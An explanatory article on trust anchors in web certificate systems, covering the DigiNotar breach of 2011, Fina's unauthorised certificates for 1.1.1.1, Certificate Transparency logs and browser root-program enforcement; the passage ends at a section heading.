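# When the authorities behind a verification scheme cannot be trusted

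## What a trust anchor is and how one can fail

A trust anchor is the party, key or device that a verification scheme accepts without further proof, and every other check in the scheme depends on it. The term comes from computer security, where it usually means an organisation whose signatures web browsers accept, but the role is much older and wider. Shareholders rely on an auditor's signature under a company's accounts, holders of inflation-linked bonds rely on a statistics office, and newspapers rely on the press offices that send them official photographs. Outside evaluators have begun to fill the same role for new AI systems. The person or program that acts on the result of such a check is called the relying party.

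### How a browser checks a website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser uses digital signatures to check that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. A signer has a private key, which nobody else should hold, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to sign a file, and anyone can then use the public key to confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. So the browser needs the bank's public key, and some assurance that the key is the bank's.

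That assurance comes in a certificate, a short signed document stating which public key belongs to which website. The organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022), in *Position Paper*, describe how the browser works its way from one certificate to the next. In the usual case there are four steps:

1. The website sends its own certificate, together with the certificate of the intermediate authority that signed it.
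2. The browser checks the signature on the site's certificate with the intermediate authority's public key, and checks the site's name and the dates.
3. The browser checks the signature on the intermediate authority's certificate with the public key of a root authority.
4. The browser looks for the root authority in its root store, the list of certificate authorities that the browser or operating system accepts. If the root is missing, the user sees a warning.

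The root is the trust anchor here, and the browser and its user are the relying parties. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) is the internet standard for the procedure. A chain passes if the anchor issued the first certificate, each later certificate names the holder of the previous one as its issuer, the last certificate is the one in question, and all of them were in date. None of these conditions tests the anchor. Cooper and colleagues call it "an input to the algorithm" and its selection "a matter of policy".

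The browser also could not learn much by examining the root's certificate, because the root signed it itself. Reddy and Wallace (2010) point out in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* that self-signed certificates give no useful way to establish their own validity. Confidence in them has to come from outside the chain, for instance from comparing a short digest of the certificate with a copy from an authoritative source. Hardly any users do this. According to *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026), most people could not say which authorities deserve trust, so browser makers keep the list for them.

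The lists differ considerably. In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues counted 432 root certificates from 133 organisations in Microsoft's store, 159 from 59 in Apple's and 158 from 55 in Mozilla's. Only 123 certificates, about a quarter of all those found, were in all three. Most of the differences have little practical effect. Microsoft accepted 69 organisations that the other two did not, but of some 585,000 website and other end certificates that could be verified with its store, only 26 could be verified with neither Apple's nor Mozilla's.

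### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed a particular file. Whether the statement in the file is true depends on what the signer did before signing. If an authority certifies an impostor's key as a bank's, the certificate's signature still passes verification, and the browser connects the user to the impostor.

In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), "valid certificate" can mean either a certificate that passes the software's checks or one whose contents deserve belief. The glossary also distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy". A component is trusted if the system's security depends on its working flawlessly. It is trustworthy if, in addition, someone can convincingly confirm its behaviour, such as by formal analysis or code review. Being in a root store makes an authority trusted. It is also some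 evidence that the authority is trustworthy, since browser makers require regular independent audits, but the browser itself checks only whether the authority is in the store.

Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used a program that searches for attacks on protocols to test a formal model of the web's certificate system. They asked whether a browser accepts a certificate only when the authority has checked that its contents are true. The program found two ways to break this rule. A corrupt intermediate authority can sign a false certificate, and a corrupt root can create a false intermediate authority that does so. The rule held when the researchers assumed neither kind of corruption occurred, so the cryptography works as long as the trust anchors and the authorities they vouch for are honest.

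### Four kinds of failure

An anchor can fail in four ways:

- Compromise: someone else uses the anchor's powers, as at DigiNotar, a certificate authority that an intruder took over in 2011.
- Carelessness: the anchor vouches for something it did not properly check, as VeriSign did in 2001 when it issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to a person with no connection to the company.
- Capture: the anchor's pay, career or orders depend on those it checks, and its findings bend accordingly.
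- Deliberate deceit: the anchor knows that a statement is false and vouches for it anyway.

The borders between these kinds of failure are not sharp. An auditor who wants to keep a client may begin by giving it the benefit of the doubt and end by signing accounts that are plainly wrong. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one kind of failure often does nothing for another. Cooper and colleagues advise authorities to keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware and to divide duties among staff. These measures hinder an intruder or a single dishonest employee, but not an authority whose management wants the false signature. Website owners can also publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for their names. The authority itself checks this record before it signs, so an intruder who controls the authority can presumably skip the check. *An Empirical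 Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (Ruohonen, 2018) therefore describes the record as a guard against mistakes.

Carelessness is the everyday kind of failure. In *Mozilla News*, a briefing to the forum where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, Wilson (2026) listed 75 compliance incidents at the authorities. In 17 of them, authorities issued certificates in breach of the rules, and in 14 they failed to disclose required information. Most such lapses never endanger users, but they show that authorities that pass their audits still make mistakes regularly. Wilson observed that the causes are shifting from staff errors to design faults in automated systems.

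A browser can detect none of the four, because every check it performs assumes the anchor's key can be trusted. Even checks for revocation, the cancelling of a certificate before it expires, have this weakness. The authority that issued a certificate normally also signs the list of cancelled ones, so an intruder who has the signing key can forge both. Evidence of a failure has to come from outside the chain. The bank, for example, knows which certificates it ordered and would recognise a false one if it saw it.

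### When any one anchor is enough

On the web, the risk grows with the number of anchors, because any authority in the root store can vouch for any website, even one that has never been its customer. Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Your Roots*, conclude that a single compromised anchor can impersonate nearly every site on the web. A bank may therefore gain little by choosing its own certificate authority carefully, because an attacker can target the weakest one in the root store.

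Suppose that a store lists 100 issuers, that each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and that they fail independently of one another. These are round numbers for illustration. A single issuer then gets through the year with probability 0.999, and all 100 do so with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. Over ten years it rises to 63%. An anchor that fails once in a thousand years sounds very safe, and yet a system that accepts any of a hundred such anchors should expect a failure about once a decade.

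When each issuer's risk is small, the combined risk is roughly that risk multiplied by the number of issuers, so a shorter list reduces it almost in proportion. The yearly figure would be 5.4% with Mozilla's 55 organisations and 12.5% with Microsoft's 133, though the second figure overstates the risk to websites because Microsoft does not accept all its roots for websites. The 69 organisations that only Microsoft accepted gave its users very few usable certificates, but in this calculation each one whose roots are accepted for websites added as much risk as a large, busy authority. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits each owner to two root certificates in Chrome's store from September 2027. This leaves fewer keys to steal but does not reduce the number of organisations that might be careless or dishonest.

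Requiring several anchors to agree makes a false statement much less likely to get through. If a scheme requires the signatures of two particular issuers, both must fail in the same year before a false statement gets through, and the chance of that is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If any two of the hundred will do, an attacker has far more pairs to choose from, and the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.46%. That is still about a twentieth of the 9.5% chance that at least one fails.

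These gains depend heavily on the issuers failing independently. Suppose that one event, such as a flaw in software that both issuers use, has a one in ten thousand chance each year of disabling them together. The risk of a joint failure is then about a hundred times the figure obtained by multiplying their separate risks. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail at once. Requiring agreement also makes the scheme less reliable, since a single issuer that is offline or unwilling can hold up a true statement.

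Rules of this kind are common outside the web. Under two-person control, which Shirey defines in the same glossary, at least two authorised people watch over sensitive material, each able to spot a wrong procedure. The web has only partly adopted the idea. Treitz and Künnemann found that the major browsers now require a certificate to carry signed promises from at least two public logs to publish it. The logs do not check whether the certificate is true, so their promises ensure at most that it is made public. *F-PKI* (Chuat, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stronger scheme, in which each user or browser maker marks some authorities as highly trusted and the browser rejects any certificate that conflicts with one issued by those authorities. A less trusted authority could then no longer overrule a highly trusted one, though somebody would still have to decide which authorities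 to trust highly.

### Who checks the anchor

Appointing someone to check an anchor that may fail creates a new anchor, because relying parties then have to believe the checker. Adding another checker only moves the problem up a step. This regress problem arises equally in scalable oversight, where AI systems oversee other AI systems.

The regress appears in Treitz and Künnemann's model when they add an outside validator who can, for example, telephone a website's owner and compare the certificate with the owner's own copy. This makes it possible to identify the authority responsible for any false certificate that the validator has checked. But every user must now trust the validator, who must also be available at all times. The same regress can occur in software. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the list of cancelled certificates is on a secure website, the browser must validate that site's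 certificate before it can read the list, which may require another list, and so on without end.

In practice, somebody decides where the regress stops. Certificate authorities answer to auditors and to the companies that run root stores, but those companies answer to nobody in the chain. Google, for example, adds and removes roots "at its sole discretion". There are also very few such companies. In 2021, Ma and colleagues found that nearly all the software they examined took its roots, directly or indirectly, from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Anyone who uses a browser has accepted its maker as an anchor above all the others, usually without knowing it.

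Checking an anchor can still help. A new checker may have less to gain from a false statement than the old one had. There can also be many checkers, and if the evidence is public and any of them can raise the alarm, only one needs to notice the problem. Twenty independent observers who each have a 10% chance of spotting a false certificate have an 88% chance of catching it between them. If they can produce the certificate, no one has to take their word for it.

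The harm from a failed anchor therefore depends a good deal on what happens afterwards. Four questions help to assess it, whether the anchor is a certificate authority or a statistics office: who noticed the failure, how long it took them, whether their evidence came from a check designed for the purpose or from luck, and who had the power to withdraw trust. That power is limited partly by the harm that using it can do. When a browser maker removes an authority from its trusted list, every honest website with a certificate from that authority can stop working, which Chuat, Krähenbühl and colleagues give as a reason why outright removal is so hard to use. Google can take a milder step in Chrome by rejecting an authority's new certificates after a set date while accepting older ones until they expire.

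## DigiNotar, a certificate authority taken over by an intruder in 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries and later became a subsidiary of the security company VASCO. It sold ordinary website certificates and "qualified" certificates, which gave a digital signature the legal force of a handwritten one. It also sold certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. The country's vehicle and property registers depended on PKIoverheid certificates. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of DigiNotar's servers and issued at least 531 false certificates. One was used to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

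Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar called in on 30 August 2011. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) set out the first findings within a week. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later, when Fox-IT was also working for the Dutch interior ministry.

### The break-in

The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers, which ran an outdated program with known security holes. One of these servers held a file with the password to a database in DigiNotar's office network, and the firewall let the server connect to that database. From there, the intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July. The intruder tried to create certificates on 2 July and failed, but succeeded on Sunday 10 July and had issued 283 false certificates by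 midnight. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July.

DigiNotar had an automatic test that should have caught this within a day by comparing the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. But the test had stopped working, and staff did not get it running again until 19 July, when it showed certificates with no matching record. According to Prins, staff revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. Also on 27 July, an outside security firm reported that the intruder had taken over several servers, including two that issued certificates. The next day, staff found that someone in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was valid.

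DigiNotar believed that it had contained the breach and told neither the browser makers nor Logius, the agency that runs PKIoverheid. Its contract obliged it to report serious incidents to Logius, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service. DigiNotar was the victim of a crime, but for almost six weeks it let others rely on its signatures without telling them what it knew.

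A message the intruder left in a script on one of the servers contained a Persian phrase that had also appeared in March 2011 after a break-in connected with Comodo, another certificate authority. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also found that the intruder, who normally connected through other people's machines, once forgot to and for five seconds exposed the address of an internet subscriber in Iran. A self-described Iranian hacker claimed both attacks. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Had Total Control Over DigiNotar Servers, Report* quotes him as saying he wanted to punish the Netherlands for the conduct of its soldiers when Serbian forces killed 8,000 Muslims sixteen years earlier.

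### What failed inside DigiNotar

DigiNotar had good physical security, but neither that nor its controls on issuing certificates stopped an intruder who came in over the network. The issuing servers were in a room that could be opened only with hand recognition and a PIN code, and two people had to approve each certificate. The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key.

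DigiNotar's network had 24 segments that were meant to be separate, but the firewall between them had many exceptions, and the intruder sent remote-control connections through a port normally used for encrypted web pages. The eight issuing servers handled certificates for different customers and purposes, but they all belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's name and password gave access to all of them. Prins found the password weak enough for a program to guess by trying combinations.

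The hardware module did not help much either. To activate a signing key, an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a code. But DigiNotar kept some keys active all the time, because its servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. Such a module protects keys from theft, but the intruder did not need to steal one, because while a key is active the module will sign whatever an authorised server sends it.

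The clean-up was harder because DigiNotar kept its logs on the issuing servers, where the intruder could delete and alter records. The logs also left out each certificate's serial number, which an authority needs to revoke the certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 false certificates but recovered only 333 of them. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the server that issued government certificates. Some of these serial numbers may have come from software errors.

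The 531 false certificates that investigators identified are a minimum. The investigators recognised them by their conspicuous names, such as the CIA, Skype and Mossad, so they could have missed a false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch company. They concluded that nobody could verify the true total.

The false Google certificate had disappeared in the same way. DigiNotar's management software no longer listed it, and its serial number remained only in a deleted file that Fox-IT later recovered, so staff missed it in July. When the certificate became public in August, they had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one.

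### How a false certificate opens a Gmail account

Gmail encrypts its traffic, so someone who merely taps the line cannot read it. An attacker who controls part of the network can redirect users to another machine, but the browser will then show a warning, because that machine has no valid certificate for Google. With a false certificate there is no warning. The technique is known as a man-in-the-middle attack, and in this case it probably worked as follows:

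1. The user enters Gmail's address, and the browser asks a name server, a kind of internet directory, which machine to contact.
2. The attacker has planted a false entry in the directory, so the answer points to the attacker's machine.
3. That machine presents the certificate signed by DigiNotar. It covers every address ending in google.com, but the public key in it belongs to the attacker.
4. The browser accepts the certificate, because DigiNotar is in its root store, and sets up an encrypted connection.
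5. The attacker decrypts whatever the user sends, and either passes it on to Google or shows an imitation of Google's login page.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues inferred from the pattern of the attack that someone had planted false name-server entries. The attack came in bursts, as it would if the false entries kept expiring. It also affected people who used encrypted connections to servers abroad. A tap on Iranian lines could not have read that traffic, but these users' computers might still have looked up addresses through a local name server.

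The attacker could capture passwords and login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Either would give access to the whole mailbox, including old messages, and the attacker could then use it to reset the person's Facebook or Twitter passwords. The danger therefore continued after the certificate stopped working, and Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and preferably change their passwords.

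The estimate of 300,000 comes from DigiNotar's own records. When a browser received the false certificate, it usually checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still valid. The server followed the standard of the time and returned "good" for any serial number that nobody had revoked, even one it had no record of. Between 30 July and 29 August it returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the others that the investigators sampled came from services that hide a user's location.

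The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because a whole office can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers sent no requests. It also doesn't show how many mailboxes the attacker opened. The requests came from 143 different networks, which suggests that the attack was not limited to a short list of targets.

The same records could have exposed the attack much earlier. From 4 August, DigiNotar's server received a large number of requests about a certificate that the company had no record of issuing, and the company apparently did not notice. Fox-IT later advised certificate authorities to watch for such requests.

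### How Chrome exposed the attack

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had shown a certificate warning and blocked Google's site. Chrome had an extra check called key pinning, which used a built-in list of the keys expected in the certificate chains of certain websites. It rejected any chain that contained none of the keys listed for that site, even if the root was in the root store. According to a rule quoted in a reader's comment under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), starting with version 13, Chrome accepted Gmail certificates from only a few authorities, and DigiNotar was not one of them.

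Pinning worked because Google knew which authorities it used and made the browser, so it could build that knowledge in. Most website owners do not make a browser. Replying to readers under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Daniel Veditz of Mozilla agreed that Google's list clearly worked but objected that hard-coding such lists "doesn't scale". The intruder also had 19 certificates for Yahoo's login page and 14 for Facebook. Fox-IT found no sign that these were used on a large scale, but an attack using them might well have lasted longer than the one on Google's users.

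The discovery also depended partly on luck. Chrome protected its own users, but one of them had to take the warning seriously and report it on a public forum. In comments on Google's announcement, several readers in Iran complained that American sanctions kept them from downloading Chrome. Google could not look for the certificate in a public log either, because Certificate Transparency did not yet exist. The large-scale interception had lasted 24 days by the time the user posted on the forum.

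Google published its warning on 29 August. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar. The company revoked the certificate that evening, 50 days after the intruder had created it.

### What the auditors had certified

DigiNotar had passed its audits. On 1 November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its services met ETSI TS 101 456, a European standard for issuers of qualified certificates. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly audits, and covered how DigiNotar registered customers and how it generated and revoked certificates. Dirkx dates the last audit report to March 2011, three months before the break-in. Kathleen Wilson (2011), who kept Mozilla's list of accepted authorities, confirmed that Mozilla relied on the certification for both ordinary website certificates and the stricter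 "extended validation" kind.

DigiNotar's auditors do not seem to have objected to the weaknesses that let the intruder in. OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, supervised qualified certificates. Its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) records the argument of DigiNotar's receiver in bankruptcy that no auditor had ever objected to the single Windows domain or the lack of central logs. OPTA replied that an auditor's silence does not prove a security measure adequate. It found that DigiNotar had broken the standard to which PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it, including the rules on access rights and the separation of roles. The receiver's argument does not show whether the auditors saw the single domain and accepted it or never checked.

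After news of the 2011 attack broke, the security company F-Secure found pages on DigiNotar's website that other hackers had planted, one of them in May 2009. F-Secure thought a link with the 2011 attack was unlikely, but the 2009 page was a visible warning sign that had stayed online through at least two rounds of auditing.

Dirkx's review helps explain how this could happen. Auditors examined an authority in full only once every three years and looked at selected areas in between. They never came unannounced. Some audits examined the technical set-up while others mainly covered management procedures, and the government's supervisors paid little attention to the difference. An auditor who reviews procedures on an agreed date may never test the administrator's password or check the firewall's exceptions. An authority also hires its own auditor, which can encourage leniency, but Dirkx mainly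 faults how the state used the audits.

All the government bodies involved relied on the auditor, so their supervision depended largely on one auditor's opinion. The interior ministry assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems separate. OPTA usually asked for the yearly audit report around August and had not yet requested the one from March.

Technical testing by another firm did not make up for this. Prins notes that the firm that wrote the July report also ran DigiNotar's regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. In that report, the firm identified two issuing servers as breached, but Fox-IT found that the intruder had reached all eight.

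### Why the browser makers removed the whole authority

When an intruder obtained false certificates through Comodo in March 2011, the browser makers blocked only those certificates, because Comodo had reported them at once and the list was complete. Mozilla said it treated DigiNotar differently because the company had kept silent for six weeks, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla's other reasons were that nobody knew how many more existed and that attackers were already using them.

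Milder measures had gaps:

- **Blocking known certificates.** A browser can block a certificate only if its maker can identify it, and for many of the false ones there was no serial number.
- **Revoking everything unknown.** On 1 September Fox-IT had DigiNotar's status server answer "revoked" for every serial number missing from its records. This helped, but only with software that asked the server. DigiNotar's software may also have let the intruder copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates while inserting a different key, and for such a copy the server would still have answered "good".
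- **Rejecting certificates issued after a certain date.** This milder step, now an option in Chrome, depends on honest dates, and the intruder may have been able to backdate certificates.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that even certificates that seemed to predate the break-in could no longer be trusted. The only exception was a group of certificates for shop payments, because the smartcard for their signing key had reportedly stayed in a vault during the break-in.

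Deleting DigiNotar's root from the browser did not guarantee that the browser would reject DigiNotar's certificates. If another authority had signed a certificate for DigiNotar, the browser could follow the chain to that authority's root and accept it. Mozilla (2011) therefore announced in a security notice of 6 September that Firefox would list DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediate authorities as explicitly distrusted.

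Removing DigiNotar also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. One reader accused Mozilla of acting as judge, jury and executioner. Veditz answered that no authority has a right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that DigiNotar's failure endangered far more people than its removal would harm. He was surely right about the numbers, since removal mainly affected DigiNotar's own customers, though these included the Dutch state.

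### A state that depended on DigiNotar

DigiNotar issued the government's certificates through a separate intermediate authority, under a root that belonged to the Dutch state. GOVCERT told Mozilla that this process was independent of the rest and that, in its assessment, the intruder had not reached it. Mozilla granted the government's request for an exemption. The Register (2011) reported that Google, and possibly Microsoft, did the same. Fox-IT had not finished checking the server, so the browser makers were relying on assurances from a government that badly needed the certificates to keep working.

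The government had little idea what would happen if DigiNotar's certificates stopped working. Dirkx found that the government did not know how many of these certificates each public body held, or which services used them. It also had not prepared a plan for such a crisis.

On Friday 2 September Fox-IT reported that the intruder had breached the server for government certificates. Overnight the government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar. According to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*, Interior Minister Piet Hein Donner told citizens on Saturday not to log in to government websites until the sites had new certificates. The state took over DigiNotar's management the same day, with its owner's agreement. Dirkx calls the takeover a leap in the dark because its legal basis was unsettled. He judges the crisis response quick and adequate, but says luck played a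 part because the news came on a Friday, which left a weekend for the most urgent work.

Google now rejected all of DigiNotar's authorities, and Mozilla ended its exemption in the update of 6 September. But Microsoft agreed to delay its automatic update in the Netherlands for a week so that organisations could replace their certificates. Many Dutch computers therefore kept accepting certificates that the Dutch government had declared unreliable. Fox-IT never found proof of a false government certificate, so the delay may have done no harm. Nobody could have known that at the time, and the two unexplained serial numbers on the server remained a reason for concern.

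Other users were just as reluctant to give up their certificates. On 14 September OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration, which obliged the company to revoke its qualified certificates. The SANS Internet Storm Center counted about 4,200 of them. Organisations of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep theirs until they had replacements, and lost. DigiNotar's qualified and government certificates ended on 28 September, a month after the forum post. Certificates for the tax administration outlasted the general revocation of 1 November because the administration had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. Fox-IT could not copy two of DigiNotar's systems for its investigation because the tax and customs service could not do without them.

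DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September 2011, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

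## Careless certificate authorities and the public logs that expose them

The DigiNotar break-in prompted engineers to build Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can search for false certificates. The logs also expose authorities that are merely careless. In September 2025 they revealed twelve certificates that Fina, Croatia's state-owned financial agency, had issued for an internet address used by the American network company Cloudflare. The earliest was about eighteen months old by then.

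### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free name server at the numeric address 1.1.1.1, and millions of devices use it to find websites. To keep its look-ups private, a device can set up an encrypted connection to the server, which proves its identity with a certificate, as a website does. This certificate has to contain the address 1.1.1.1 because a device cannot look up the server's name before it has a name server to use.

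According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina issued the twelve certificates between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Industry rules require an authority to check that the applicant controls every name and address in a certificate, which Fina cannot have done. The certificates also listed website names such as test1.hr and test12.hr, most of which nobody had registered, and at least one named a fictional company, TEST D.D., as the owner.

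Fina said that it had been testing its own systems in the production environment, with its real signing keys, and that someone had made an error when entering the addresses. The invented names fit this account. But Fina described the consequence of the error as the appearance of the certificates in the public logs. Cloudflare replied that the mistake was signing a certificate for an address Fina did not control, when it could have used one of its own, and not publishing the certificates.

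The dates suggest this was more than one slip. Fina cancelled five of the twelve certificates within 35 minutes of issuing them and another four after roughly three to six weeks. It cancelled three of those four within five minutes of each other on 6 November 2024, which looks like a deliberate clean-up, but then it issued six more.

On 3 September 2025, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), an outside researcher's post to a public Mozilla mailing list, described three certificates that were still valid. Someone had posted about a certificate on the forum Hacker News two days earlier, and Cloudflare had since received two private reports through its programme for security researchers, but its staff misjudged both. Cloudflare's staff replied to Zhang's message within 34 minutes and alerted Fina and Microsoft soon afterwards. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the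 last three the next morning.

### Who was at risk

To impersonate the name server, an attacker needed the private key for one of the certificates, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to divert the victim's traffic. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them before revoking the certificates, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this.

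Cloudflare could check for only some of the ways an attacker might have intercepted traffic. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can draw traffic to the wrong place. Cloudflare searched past announcements for 1.1.1.1 and found no sign of a false one. But an attacker who already sat between the user and the server, for instance by controlling a wireless network, would probably have left no trace that Cloudflare could see, so Cloudflare's finding of no evidence of misuse does not rule out misuse.

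The risk depended mostly on the victim's software. Microsoft included Fina in the Windows root store, which its Edge browser also uses. Google, Apple and Mozilla did not, so Chrome, Safari and Firefox would have rejected the certificates by default. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about certificate security, adds that browsers usually contact Cloudflare's server by name and would have rejected a certificate that covered only the IP address. The certificates were therefore mainly a risk to Windows programs that connected to the IP address directly.

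The blog also warns that an attacker could have taken control of a victim's secure web sessions. This seems too strong, because the attacker would also have needed a false certificate for each website they imitated, as in the attack on Gmail. The attacker could still have read the victim's look-ups, blocked websites and redirected unencrypted connections.

Microsoft's users got very little in return for this risk, since Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates in September 2025.

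### How Certificate Transparency works

Logging happens mostly before a certificate comes into use:

1. The authority sends a log a precertificate, which is a signed draft of the certificate with a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps from several logs into the final certificate and signs it.
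4. The log adds the entry to its records and publishes a new signed summary of everything it contains.
5. When a user visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if there are fewer than two.
6. Programs called monitors read all new entries and warn website owners about certificates for their names.

A dishonest log operator could still promise to add an entry and then leave it out, or delete it later. The logs guard against this with a Merkle tree, a way of summarising a long list so that nobody can change an entry without changing the summary. The tree relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

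Suppose that a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The log computes

- a fingerprint for each certificate: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- a fingerprint for each pair: ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)
- a fingerprint for the whole list, called the root: r = H(ab, cd)

The log then signs r. The operator can prove that C is in the list by supplying only d and ab. Anyone who has C can compute c, combine it with d to get cd, combine ab with cd, and compare the result with the signed r. If they match, C was in the list when the log signed r. If the operator had replaced C with another certificate, c, cd and the root would all be different.

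This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the list grows, because doubling the list adds only one fingerprint. A list of four certificates requires two fingerprints, and a list of a billion requires 30, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's list contains all of yesterday's in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

A log's operator could still keep two lists and show the one with the false certificate to its victims and the clean one to everybody else. Each list, checked on its own, would pass every test. Observers have to compare the signed roots they have received to catch this. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the log, prove that the operator cheated. Browsers usually check only the log's promise when they open a website, so they depend on others to make these comparisons. Requiring promises from two logs helps, since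 the cheating would have to involve both.

### Public entries that nobody acted on

This cryptography worked in the Fina case. The certificates were in the logs, and Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find them because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates. It admits to three failures. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses. It lacked an adequate filter to pick out suspicious certificates from the huge number issued for its own names. It also had not switched on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy.

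Cloudflare was also lucky that the certificates were in the logs at all. Browsers require timestamps from the logs, but most name-server software does not. Fina could have skipped the logs, and a program that trusted Fina without requiring timestamps would still have accepted the certificates.

Within a day of starting to look, readers of the mailing list found more, including a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and certificates for private network addresses and for website names with spaces in them. One reader said it would take a while to list all of Fina's mistakes.

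Unmitigated Risk argues that auditors should have caught at least one of the twelve certificates, but that may be asking too much of them. The blog mentions an audit sample of roughly 3% of an authority's certificates. A random sample of that size has a chance of

1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 0.31

of including one or more of the twelve. An honest auditor would therefore have missed all of them about two times in three. A program that reads the whole log would miss none, provided that someone has told it what to look for.

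### How browser makers police authorities

Each major browser maker has a root program, whose staff use a set of rules to decide which authorities to accept. An authority that breaks the rules has to publish a report on what happened, why, and what it will change. Outsiders can read these reports and question the authority, and over several years the reports form a record of its conduct.

Google has removed authorities because of such records, without evidence of an attack. In June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established American authority that had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites "a pattern of compliance failures", unmet commitments and a lack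 of measurable progress. Google considers whether an authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it.

The announcement describes the conduct only in general terms. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), which supports the decision, explains what such conduct usually looks like. An authority blames a missed review or a software bug without asking why the bug was possible, makes the same mistake again, and does not make the fixes it promised. Some authorities also argue that a breach of the rules does not affect security. That may be true of a single breach, but an authority that cannot follow minor rules gives little reason to believe it follows the important ones.

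For both companies, Chrome rejected only certificates whose earliest log timestamp was later than 31 July 2025. Websites with older certificates kept working and could switch to another authority when those certificates expired. At the time, certificates could last at most 398 days, so the last of the old ones expired by early September 2026.

An authority cannot change the log's timestamp without the log operator's help, which makes backdating, a worry with DigiNotar, much harder. But this kind of cut-off suits only careless authorities, because Chrome would continue to accept any false certificates that an intruder had already obtained.

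An authority can accidentally change which issuers a browser trusts. In 2026, the Japanese authority SECOM reported on Mozilla's public incident tracker that in April 2025 it had used a root trusted by Chrome to sign a certificate for one of its own newer roots. Another company, Japan Registry Services, ran two intermediate authorities under the newer root. The new signature linked them to Chrome's root store, so the company could use them to issue certificates that Chrome would accept for any website. Google requires prior approval for this and had not given it.

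SECOM had asked Google about the plan in December 2024. Google replied that no application was necessary, because it understood that SECOM owned both the root that would sign and the root that would receive the signature. SECOM did own both, but it had checked only the two roots and did not mention the outside company's two authorities further down the chain. Google noticed the problem in August 2026, sixteen months after the signature, while reviewing SECOM's records. By then the two authorities had issued 53,962 website certificates that Chrome could accept because of the signature. SECOM found nothing wrong with any of them, did not revoke them, and applied for approval retrospectively. It conceded in its report that its internal controls had not detected the problem.

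### Browser makers and the European list

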